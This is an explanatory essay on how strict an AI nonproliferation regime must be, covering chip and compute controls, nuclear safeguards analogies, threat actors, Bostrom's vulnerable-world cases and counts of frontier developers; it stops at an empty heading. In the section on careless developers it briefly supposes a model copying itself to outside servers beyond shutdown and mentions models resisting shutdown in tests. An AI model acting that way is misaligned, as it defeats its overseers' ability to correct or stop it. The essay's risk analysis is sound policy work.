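# How strict an AI nonproliferation regime must be, and which threat assumptions decide it

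## What AI nonproliferation regimes control and how they differ in strength

An AI nonproliferation regime is a set of rules that limits who can build or run AI systems capable of serious harm. The term comes from nuclear policy, where nonproliferation means keeping nuclear weapons from states that do not have them. No complete regime exists for AI, but parts of one do. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) calls this the beginning of a de facto nonproliferation regime. Proposals for going further range from having a few companies file reports to halting the advance of AI worldwide for decades. Much of this variation comes from different estimates of how much hardware it takes to build or run a dangerous system, who could do it, and how soon.

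### Training, running and the chips that do both

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers pass huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and gradually adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Inference, or running the finished model, uses the weights to answer a question or carry out a task without changing them.

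Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, while running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen. Anyone who gets hold of the weights can therefore run the model without the chips needed to train it.

Researchers measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. They measure a stock of chips by its speed, often in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia data-centre chip. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put one H100 at 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, or roughly 10^15. At that speed, one chip would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, and a thousand chips would need 12 days. Real training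 runs reach perhaps half the rated speed, which doubles both times. A legal limit on total operations therefore does little unless someone also monitors how many chips people gather in one place, and proposals often include both numbers.

Chips are also the easiest ingredient of AI development to monitor, because they are physical objects that need a building and power, and only one person can use a chip at a time. AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people too, but anyone can copy a dataset, a published method or model weights almost for free, and nobody can recall the copies. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

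Few firms can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print these chips, and just three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need.

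### Seven levels of control

Regimes differ in what they reach for, and a scale from 0 to 6 is enough to sort them.

| Level | What the regime controls | Who bears most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; society adapts | Operators of systems that AI could attack |
| 1 | Developer reporting | AI developers and cloud companies |
| 2 | Chip supply | Makers of chips and chipmaking machines; buyers in restricted countries |
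| 3 | Facilities and training runs | Owners of data centres, down to small clusters |
| 4 | Research | AI researchers and their employers |
| 5 | Consumer hardware | Owners of fast home computers |
| 6 | Individuals | Potentially everyone |

Level 0 does not restrict AI development. Governments focus on defence, for instance by requiring hospitals and power companies to fix known software flaws within a set number of days. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Some attacks, perhaps biological ones, may stay cheaper than any defence against them, and even if defenders eventually catch up, there may be a dangerous period before they do.

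A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, is an example of level 1. It required companies to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Officials could therefore see the largest projects, at a time when only tens of organisations worked at the frontier. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a stricter version, in which the cloud company confirms that a developer has given notice before providing access to a large block of chips.

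The American export controls belong to level 2. They define restricted chips by performance, under the control numbers 3A090 and 4A090, and leave out gaming chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls assume there are ways to check who uses a chip after its sale and to catch chips diverted through third countries, but provide neither.

At Level 3, inspectors enter the buildings. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, nobody may train a model using more than 10^24 operations, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, must be kept in a monitored facility. The drafters think they can exempt smaller clusters because 16 of these chips running at full speed would take two years to reach 10^24 operations. In the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten,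 the thresholds above which four proposals ban training range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, so the thresholds of two regimes at the same level can differ a thousandfold.

All chip-based controls weaken as programmers learn to do more with less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten call the amount of compute at which a control stops working its enforcement breaking point. Level 4 bans research into more efficient training methods to try to keep controls from reaching that point. The ban affects a small group, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of people, according to Scher (2026). *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher's paper, lists 28 ways to check compliance, including whistleblower rewards, interviews with researchers and automated review of a company's code.

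Most of these methods monitor people and organisations because algorithmic research can use too little computing hardware for any known method to find reliably. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them on fewer than 8 H100-equivalents.

Level 5 extends control to equipment that ordinary people own. A rule might require shops to register buyers of fast graphics cards, or manufacturers to cap the speed of those cards on AI work. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is otherwise among the strictest, but they are unsure whether anyone could monitor home computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing.

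At level 6 the state monitors individuals. A law might, for example, require every private computer to have software that logs the programs it runs. Scher's options for level 4 already include limited forms of this, such as monitoring software on researchers' work devices and intelligence gathering on named individuals. Such monitoring is an intrusive condition of employment for a few thousand specialists, but extending it to a whole population would be mass surveillance.

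A higher number means that control comes closer to ordinary people, but a regime at one level need not include the controls below it. For example, the United States restricted chip exports a year before it required developers to report. Scher and colleagues propose research limits so that governments will never need to police home computers, which makes level 4 a substitute for level 5.

Release and weight controls are separate from the scale because a government can add them at any level. They include bans on publishing the weights of certain models, security standards against theft, and duties to identify customers. They matter because training a model takes far more compute than running it. Sastry and colleagues warn that once a developer publishes a model's weights, a person with moderate skill can use the model without the compute needed to train it. A level 1 regime that keeps weights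 secret might therefore contain a dangerous model better than a level 3 regime that lets the developer publish them.

### What "minimum sufficient" means

Every level of control imposes burdens, so the aim is to find the minimum sufficient regime, which is the least intrusive set of controls that keeps the chance of a stated harm below a stated level for a stated time. Nobody can judge whether a given regime is too weak or too strong until the harm, the acceptable chance of it, and the time period are specified.

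The first thing to specify about an AI nonproliferation regime is the harm it is meant to prevent. Stopping a criminal gang from running an AI hacking tool is a different task from stopping a government from building a system that nobody can control.

The second is the residual probability, the risk that remains with the regime in force. Scher and colleagues reject even a 10% chance of human extinction, but that leaves open what lower chance would be tolerable. A regime designed to eliminate the risk would go to level 6 and still fall short.

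People most easily forget to specify how long a regime must work. Suppose that a dangerous model today takes 10,000 H100-equivalents running for a few months, and that inspectors reliably control every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Suppose also that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use. After five years, the same model takes 10,000 ÷ 3^5, or about 41 H100-equivalents, for the same few months. Inspectors still control clusters of that size. During the sixth year the requirement falls below their threshold, and by the end of the ninth it is about half an H100-equivalent.

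This regime is sufficient for five years but not for thirty, even if nobody smuggles a chip or deceives an inspector. It fails if the computing power needed to train the model keeps falling for just six years. A government that wants thirty years of protection has to slow that fall, extend controls to computers in people's homes, or use the first five years to build defences good enough that the model no longer poses a serious threat.

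### Sizing controls from a threat estimate

Nuclear inspectors have worked from estimates like these for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. It starts from a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a state to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

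The other estimate is conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The glossary gives 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

Those estimates determine how often inspectors must look. In the 2001 edition, the IAEA goals for detecting a diversion were one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. When checking a plant's accounts, the agency planned for a 90% chance of detection where it wanted a high probability and 20% where a low one was enough. The controls match the threat only approximately, since a month is longer than the ten days that plutonium metal requires, and the agency accepts some risk there. But outsiders can see and challenge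 the estimate behind each rule.

Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the International Atomic Energy Agency's earlier system concentrated on the plants that states declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. The earlier system failed less because of its kilogram thresholds than because it assumed the danger would come from declared sites.

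Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misleading for three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses. Second, governments cannot withhold any ingredient of AI as they withhold plutonium, because traffickers already smuggle advanced chips and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, AI's strategic value grows gradually, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position at once. They would rather strengthen standards bodies and sector regulators, on the model of the International Civil Aviation Organization.

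Much of this is valid criticism of copying nuclear institutions, but it does not apply to the method for deciding how strict checks must be, which is all the nuclear comparison needs to provide here. The method is to estimate how much of the controlled item the harm requires and how quickly someone could use it, and then set the checks to match. This does not assume that chip controls will work. If dangerous AI turns out to need very little hardware, the method will show that no tolerable chip control is sufficient, and Horowitz and Kahn's preference for ordinary regulation will look stronger.

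Their second point is also open to dispute. The policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks chip supply is easier to monitor than nuclear supply, noting in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that there is one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers.

Their third point does change the calculation. If AI becomes dangerous by degrees, it has no single significant quantity, and each harm needs its own figure. Those figures would also keep falling, because the compute needed for a given AI capability shrinks every year, whereas physics fixes the plutonium needed for a bomb within narrow limits. The AI counterpart of conversion time is even more uncertain. Brundage notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a weapon, and that the equivalent interval in AI might be months or minutes.

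Eight estimates, or threat parameters, do for AI what kilograms and weeks do in the nuclear glossary. In order, they are:

1. whether the danger comes from careless developers or from deliberate attackers;
2. how many actors could build a dangerous system;
3. whether training or use is the dangerous step;
4. how much compute the dangerous capability requires;
5. how fast that requirement falls;
6. how many chips are already beyond a regulator's control;
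7. how far developers can spread one training run over many small sites;
8. how much spread of the capability defenders can absorb.

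## Separating careless developers from deliberate attackers

A rule that prevents disasters caused by careless developers may do nothing about deliberate attackers, and vice versa, because different people would have to change their behavior. For example, a company could train a model it believes to be safe, and the model could copy itself to outside servers where nobody can shut it down. A terrorist group could use a different model to help it design a virus. Either event could kill a great many people.

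The company's problem is misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The developers have lost control if they can no longer correct or stop it. The terrorists' case is misuse, in which the model does what its users want. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues for analysing the two separately, since loss of control begins inside the system and misuse begins with an outsider. The paper finds most components of loss of control only weakly plausible, but considers the uncertainty large enough to justify further study. Among official bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as biological and cyber attacks, while the Korea AI Safety Institute also covers loss of control.

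### What works on a developer and what works on an attacker

A careless developer does not want a disaster and would probably suffer from one, so evidence of danger, such as a test in which its model resists shutdown, gives it a reason to stop. Governments have a similar reason to cooperate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that, although nobody knows how likely a loss of control is, there is relatively more international agreement that it should be avoided.

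The same kind of evidence also helps attackers. When a published test shows that a model can help make a virus, developers learn to add safeguards, but terrorists also learn which model to steal. A regime meant to prevent carelessness should therefore publish most of its findings, while a regime meant to prevent attacks has to share some of them only with the people who can fix the problem.

Fines and lawsuits also work better on a company, which has assets to lose. But a developer who believes its model is safe will not fear a penalty for causing a catastrophe, because it doesn't expect to cause one. So the law has to punish something earlier and easier to see, such as skipping a required test. Criminals who want money probably fear prison too, but people willing to die for a cause do not.

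A licence works when the applicant needs something in return, such as customers, investors or a cloud contract. Attackers will not apply, or will lie, so a licence meant to stop them has to bind whoever sells the chips or access to the model. Compulsory disclosure also depends on the developer's cooperation. Scher describes a possible agreement that would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and cap the finished model's scores on tests of AI research ability. Such a rule suits developers who will let an inspector examine their data.

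Even well-meaning developers compete with one another, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026) concludes that voluntary self-governance by the leading companies is proving inadequate "precisely where it matters most". The rules for them therefore have to be binding. Most careless developers work in the open because they have a product to sell, so inspectors can start from a list of known firms. Inspectors have to search for attackers, who hide from the start.

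Attackers are usually poorer as well, so chip controls can stop many of them from training a model, but those controls do not stop anyone from stealing one. Scher thinks company security is unlikely to withstand a well-funded state, though a state that has stolen a model or a training method may then guard it against further spread.

How many failures society can survive matters as much as who causes them. *Signals in the Noise* describes a scale that runs from "deviation", which people can contain easily, through "bounded" loss of control, which is severe and hard to contain, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. If the first accidents are deviations, developers can learn from them and regulators can tighten the rules afterwards, but the regime has to work from the start if the first accident could be permanent. Misuse varies in the same way, since a country can survive thousands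 of AI-assisted frauds but perhaps not one engineered pandemic.

### Bostrom's vulnerable worlds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a more general way to sort these dangers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless states become far better at policing individuals, cooperating with each other, or both. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

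In Bostrom's "easy nukes" case, a Type-1 vulnerability, anyone can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Nearly everyone would refuse to use one, so the danger comes from what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

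Deterrence fails against deliberate attackers even if the police catch every one. Persuading some of them to change their minds helps little, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom estimates that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. The remaining options are to keep the means of attack out of everyone's hands or to watch everyone.

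Restricting access to the means of causing harm is much less intrusive, and it works while those means are scarce. Bostrom suggests that a few monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. Controls on chips and model weights, at levels 2 and 3 of the scale, restrict access to dangerous AI in the same way, for as long as a dangerous model needs a lot of hardware. If the ingredients are already everywhere, only level 6 remains. Bostrom imagines every person wearing a collar with cameras and microphones that software monitors in real time. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

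Bostrom's other cases do not require malice. In "safe first strike", a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating, such as launching a nuclear attack before the enemy does. He puts the race to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, in this category. A leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone more reckless. Domestic surveillance does not solve this, since the government may be one of the racers. The racers need an agreement that lets each check that the others are complying, which for AI means something like level 3.

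In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario (Type-2b), millions of actors each do a little harm because they gain from it. Bostrom guesses that a private gain of less than 1% of annual income could tempt half the world's population. But the harm builds up slowly, so authorities can punish people afterwards and don't need to catch everyone. Reporting duties, taxes and liability may be enough if most countries adopt them.

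Bostrom adds a Type-0 case for pure accident, in which even well-coordinated actors go ahead because they have missed a hidden danger. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. The remedy for this kind of error is more testing before launch.

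Careless AI developers therefore need different rules depending on whether they see the danger. A developer that has overlooked it needs test results, and level 1 may be enough. If a developer already has those results and sees the danger but fears its rivals, it needs assurance that they will stop too.

Critics have mostly attacked the case for surveillance. In his 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson objects that nobody has produced a data series showing small groups becoming more destructive over time. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend and calculated that assault rifles and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar. Hanson also warns that extreme cases make bad law, and that Bostrom neglects the dangers of stronger government. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, see the hypothesis as leading to global surveillance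 and pre-emptive policing. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* replies that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use could kill billions.

The reply is fair to Bostrom, but Hanson's point still counts against anyone who proposes level 5 or 6 for AI today. Past trends cannot rule out a new kind of weapon, but they do mean the proposer should name the specific capability and show that a small group could use it.

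Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the apocalyptic residual has no fixed size. In his view, totalitarian rule radicalises people, so heavy surveillance could create some of the attackers it is supposed to catch. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but even a small effect could build up over the decades that a level 6 regime would have to last. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies and identify the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them.

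### The state that signs and cheats

A government might sign a treaty that limits AI training and then secretly train a model larger than the treaty allows, because it wants an advantage and thinks the danger is smaller than other governments say. Like a careless developer, it doesn't intend to cause a catastrophe, but it evades the rules deliberately, as an attacker would, and has a bigger budget than most attackers.

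Such a choice can be rational. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If that government thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction, it will build one.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when two states would rather pause. Each state either pauses or races, and a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both. The cost of that catastrophe is C, measured so that winning safely is worth 1. Q is the rival's chance of winning when both states follow the same policy. If the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure what it takes to win, the model's formulas reduce to two conditions:

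- A state pauses alongside a rival that pauses if C is at least 5.2Q − 1.
- A state pauses even while its rival races if C is at least 19.7Q − 1.

For two evenly matched states, Q is 0.5 and the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Between those values, each state will pause only if it believes the other is pausing, so an agreement depends on what each can find out about the other.

If one state has a 90% chance of winning, it pauses whatever its rival does once C reaches about 1. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.7, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Between those costs, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which the paper calls Subversion. Both states in the model see the same cost, but a laggard that underrates the danger would race even when the true cost is far above 3.7. The thresholds are illustrative, since the model allows only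 one move and takes its 15% from expert surveys, but they show how a state can break a pause without intending harm.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about cooperation. They argue that informed states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one cheats, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their definition requires this order.) With these payoffs, a state should comply if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so verification can be far from perfect.

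The result depends on cheating being worth so little. Suppose that a state values a secret lead at 12 instead of 2, and that discovery would restart the race, which it values at 1. It will then comply only if inspectors have at least an 18% chance of catching it. If it values the lead at 100, they need a 91% chance. They also have to find the project before it finishes. The state's opinion of the danger therefore partly determines how intrusive inspections must be, and other governments can only guess at that opinion.

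Inspectors can also see things they were not sent to check. In the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, according to an article on the website War on the Rocks, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit to check was also a chance to spy. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests.

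Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easier to inspect than AI in general, because it would need the largest data centres and because states could keep their military systems elsewhere. They concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. Verification will not suit every use of AI. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons.

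### Whether misalignment needs the milder regime

Many people assume that misalignment calls for lighter controls than misuse, because developers do not want to lose control of their own systems. This holds if dangerous training is expensive and developers respond to evidence, since regulators then only need to persuade a few large companies that have good reason to listen. If those companies are racing each other, the regime needs enforceable limits, but only on large training runs.

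It fails if a careless actor with little money can do the dangerous training. Suppose that 100,000 people can afford it. If one person in a million is malicious, there is probably no attacker among them. If one in a hundred thinks the danger is exaggerated, a thousand well-meaning people may go ahead. Cheap misalignment could therefore require a stricter regime than cheap misuse, reaching level 4 or 5, because honest mistakes are much more common than a wish to destroy. Bostrom similarly describes accidental devastation as the limiting case of "easy nukes", in which no malicious people are required.

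Mild controls are sometimes enough to address misuse. If a dangerous model is expensive to train and runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can check its customers and refuse suspicious requests. That protection lasts until someone steals or publishes the weights.

### A checklist for classifying a threat

| Question | Careless developer | Attacker | Defecting state |
|---|---|---|---|
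| Would good evidence of danger stop it? | Yes, unless it is racing | No | Only if it trusts the evidence and its rivals |
| Do penalties deter it? | Yes, if they punish skipped precautions | Some criminals, but not the apocalyptic residual | Only if discovery is likely and costly |
| Will it register and disclose? | Usually | No | Yes, but incompletely |
| Where should inspectors look? | At declared projects | At sellers, stolen weights and hidden sites | At declared and hidden sites |
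| What would make the regime stricter? | Cheap training | Cheap use and widely available weights | A larger expected advantage from cheating |

Whatever the column, regulators should also ask whether one failure would be enough. If so, penalties after the event cannot be the main control.

How people respond to the rules tends to reveal a wrong classification. A developer that knows its system failed a safety test and launches it anyway probably fears a rival, and more test results will not help. Missing chips, or records that do not match a site's electricity use, suggest concealment where the regulator had assumed carelessness. Near-accidents at small, unlicensed projects suggest that dangerous training has become cheaper than the regime assumed. But if years of intrusive searches turn up only late paperwork and honest misunderstandings, the regulator is probably treating careless people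 as attackers.

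## Counting the actors able to build dangerous AI

Every additional company or government that can build a dangerous system raises the chance that one of them goes ahead when it should not, even if all of them are careful and mean well. Each can act alone, so the most optimistic one tends to decide the outcome for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse.

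They imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. If nineteen decide against it and one goes ahead, the temperature still falls for all twenty. In one of their real cases, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one. The landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two in 1859 for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

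### How one optimist decides for everyone

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, N actors consider the same step, such as training a particular AI system. Each actor estimates the step's true value to the world, with its own random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors average out to zero, so no actor is biased towards going ahead. If p is the chance that any given actor mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

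If the errors follow a normal distribution and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single actor proceeds 16% of the time, at least one of five proceeds 58% of the time, and at least one of twenty proceeds 97% of the time. The average of twenty estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone proceeds.

Actors who know about the curse can correct for it. They can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, or each can require stronger evidence than it would if acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if good and bad steps are equally common, four actors do best when each proceeds only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. For the harmful step in the example, this cuts the chance that someone proceeds from 50% to 9%. Actors can also leave the decision to the group by obeying an existing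 law or holding a vote. A majority vote among five would approve the harmful step only 3% of the time.

These remedies are harder to apply to AI. Explaining why a system is dangerous may reveal how to build it, and a vote does not bind a developer that refuses to take part. National laws help within a country, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that they can recreate the problem between countries, because the most permissive government then decides for the rest. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas add that people can build institutions that make such situations rarer. A nonproliferation regime would be one such institution, since it would reduce the number of actors able to build dangerous AI.

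The percentages assume that actors make errors independently, but AI developers' errors are correlated because they read the same research, run similar tests and hire each other's staff. If the correlation is 0.5, the chance that at least one proceeds falls from 58% to 41% for five actors, and from 97% to 65% for twenty. If they all make the same error, the chance is 16% for any number of actors.

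Shared errors can also make it more likely that someone proceeds. People who think a technology is too dangerous tend not to found companies to build it, so the developers who remain may all be too optimistic. If they all overrate the step by half a standard deviation, and their other errors are independent, at least one of five will proceed 84% of the time. Voting helps less in that case, because the majority may share the mistake.

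### Turning a count into a risk

The curse describes a single decision by well-meaning actors. To estimate the risk over time, a regulator can let p be the chance that one actor causes the harm in a given year, whether through misjudgement, theft or malice. With n similar and independent actors, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The regulator can then set a tolerable yearly risk and solve for the largest p that each actor can be allowed.

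| Number of actors | Yearly risk if each has a 1% chance of causing the harm | Yearly chance per actor that keeps the ten-year risk to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 18% | About 1 in 3,900 |
| 100 | 63% | About 1 in 19,500 |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | About 1 in 195,000 |

Even the standard for five actors is demanding, since each may have only about a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. A good safety record would not show that they had met it. If each had a 1% chance, ten times the permitted level, the five would still have a 60% chance of getting through a decade without a disaster. The regulator therefore has to judge them by their precautions and near-accidents.

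Real actors also differ in how much risk they pose. If four developers each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 2% chance, the fifth accounts for about five-sixths of the total risk. Removing one of the other four would barely reduce that total. A regulator with limited staff should look for the riskiest developer before trying to reduce the number of developers.

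### How many there are now

The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 models, released or announced by mid-2025, that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. They came from 12 developers, of which seven were American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also reached that threshold. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 operations, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative.

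Fewer actors are at the frontier. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing data on who uses AI chips, initially covering "five leading labs", according to its *Leading AI companies*.

A list of past models leaves out secret government projects and anyone who could train such a model but has not. Epoch AI, for example, counts Microsoft among the companies with enough hardware for such training, but none of the 33 models is Microsoft's. A regulator should start with developers that have already trained a model of the relevant size, add companies with enough chips, and then add governments that could take over a company's chips or build their own cluster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If governments can control the companies on their territory, the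 number of actors that matter at the frontier may be as low as two.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds. They projected that the world's total AI computing would grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models. They then divided that share among large and small models as developers had from 2017 to 2023.

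| Models released by the end of | Above 10^25 operations (90% range) | Above 10^26 operations (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The forecast for 10^25 started well, since Epoch AI's total of 33 was already within the 2025 range by mid-2025. Nobody can properly check the 2026 figures from public data. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough public estimate of its training compute, although the companies know how much they used. Epoch AI warns that the most speculative existing estimates may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction.

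Two other pieces of evidence weakly support the forecast. Kumar and Manning's method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its 90% ranges, but they fitted it to data that included those years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. Both projections draw on the same database, so gaps in it could affect both.

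Counting models also overstates the number of actors, because one developer can release several. The 12 developers on Epoch AI's list averaged almost three models each. At that rate, Kumar and Manning's middle forecasts imply about 28 developers with models above 10^25 FLOP and nine with models above 10^26 by the end of 2026. For the end of 2028, they imply 60 and 29. These conversions are crude, because existing developers may release more models each year without any new developers appearing.

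Counts at a fixed number of operations understate how quickly a capability spreads, because the compute it requires keeps falling. If that requirement falls threefold a year, the rate used earlier, a model that took 10^26 operations at the end of 2024 would take about 10^25 two years later. To count who could match it at the end of 2026, a regulator should use the forecast for 10^25 operations (77 models, or about 28 developers) rather than the one for 10^26 (24 models).

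The number of leading companies can therefore stay small while the number of those able to build dangerous AI grows. Kumar and Manning expect only 14 to 16 new models a year to be within a factor of ten of the largest one, with little change through 2028. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the American security think tank CNAS, likewise projected that a few companies would dominate the frontier while older capabilities spread rapidly. The relevant number for a nonproliferation regime is how many actors can reach the dangerous level, even if that level is now far behind the best systems.

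### Which controls suit which number

A handful of actors can negotiate because each can identify the others and watch what they do. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that companies in democracies set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. As a first step, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have.

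Even with so few companies, a voluntary deal has limits. Amodei expected some kinds of coordination to be legally difficult without government support. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and speed limits.

Some proposals work only with very few parties. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI jointly. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the plan's main mechanism. Roughly, every AI researcher can see or run whatever any other researcher can, and the parties then discuss what to ban. Two governments that already have similar abilities might accept this. If dozens of weaker actors joined, they would learn from the shared research how to build the systems that the agreement was meant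 to contain.

Each new party can also block a deal that needs everyone's consent, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as the same curse in reverse. If each party independently has a 90% chance of ratifying a treaty, the chance that all of them ratify is 59% with five parties and 12% with twenty.

If dozens of actors can build dangerous AI, governments need licences and inspections so that the rules also apply to developers that took no part in the talks. Suppose licensing cuts each developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. Fifty licensed developers would then create the same yearly risk, 4.9%, as five unlicensed ones. Licensing that effective can offset a tenfold increase in the number of developers, but further growth would require better inspections.

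Kumar and Manning warn that the growing number of models could strain regulators. Regulators could limit the work by covering only models close to the largest one, so that the threshold rises with the frontier and inspectors deal with about 15 new models a year. But a model would then leave the system as soon as others overtook it, even though it could help someone make a virus just as well as before. A rising threshold therefore suits dangers that appear only at the frontier, but not capabilities that stay dangerous as they spread.

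With thousands of actors, no inspector could show that each had less than a one-in-195,000 chance per year of causing a disaster. Governments then have to restrict the hardware, as at level 5, or prepare society for the harm, as at level 0. Publishing a dangerous model's weights can raise the number of actors into the thousands overnight.

The boundaries between these groups are not exact. Two hostile governments may be harder to bring to an agreement than twenty companies in one country, where a single law can bind them all. A regulator should also plan for the number of capable developers it expects when the rules take effect. If a licensing law takes three years to pass and that number doubles in the meantime, a system designed for today's number will be half the size it needs to be.

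### The cost of having very few

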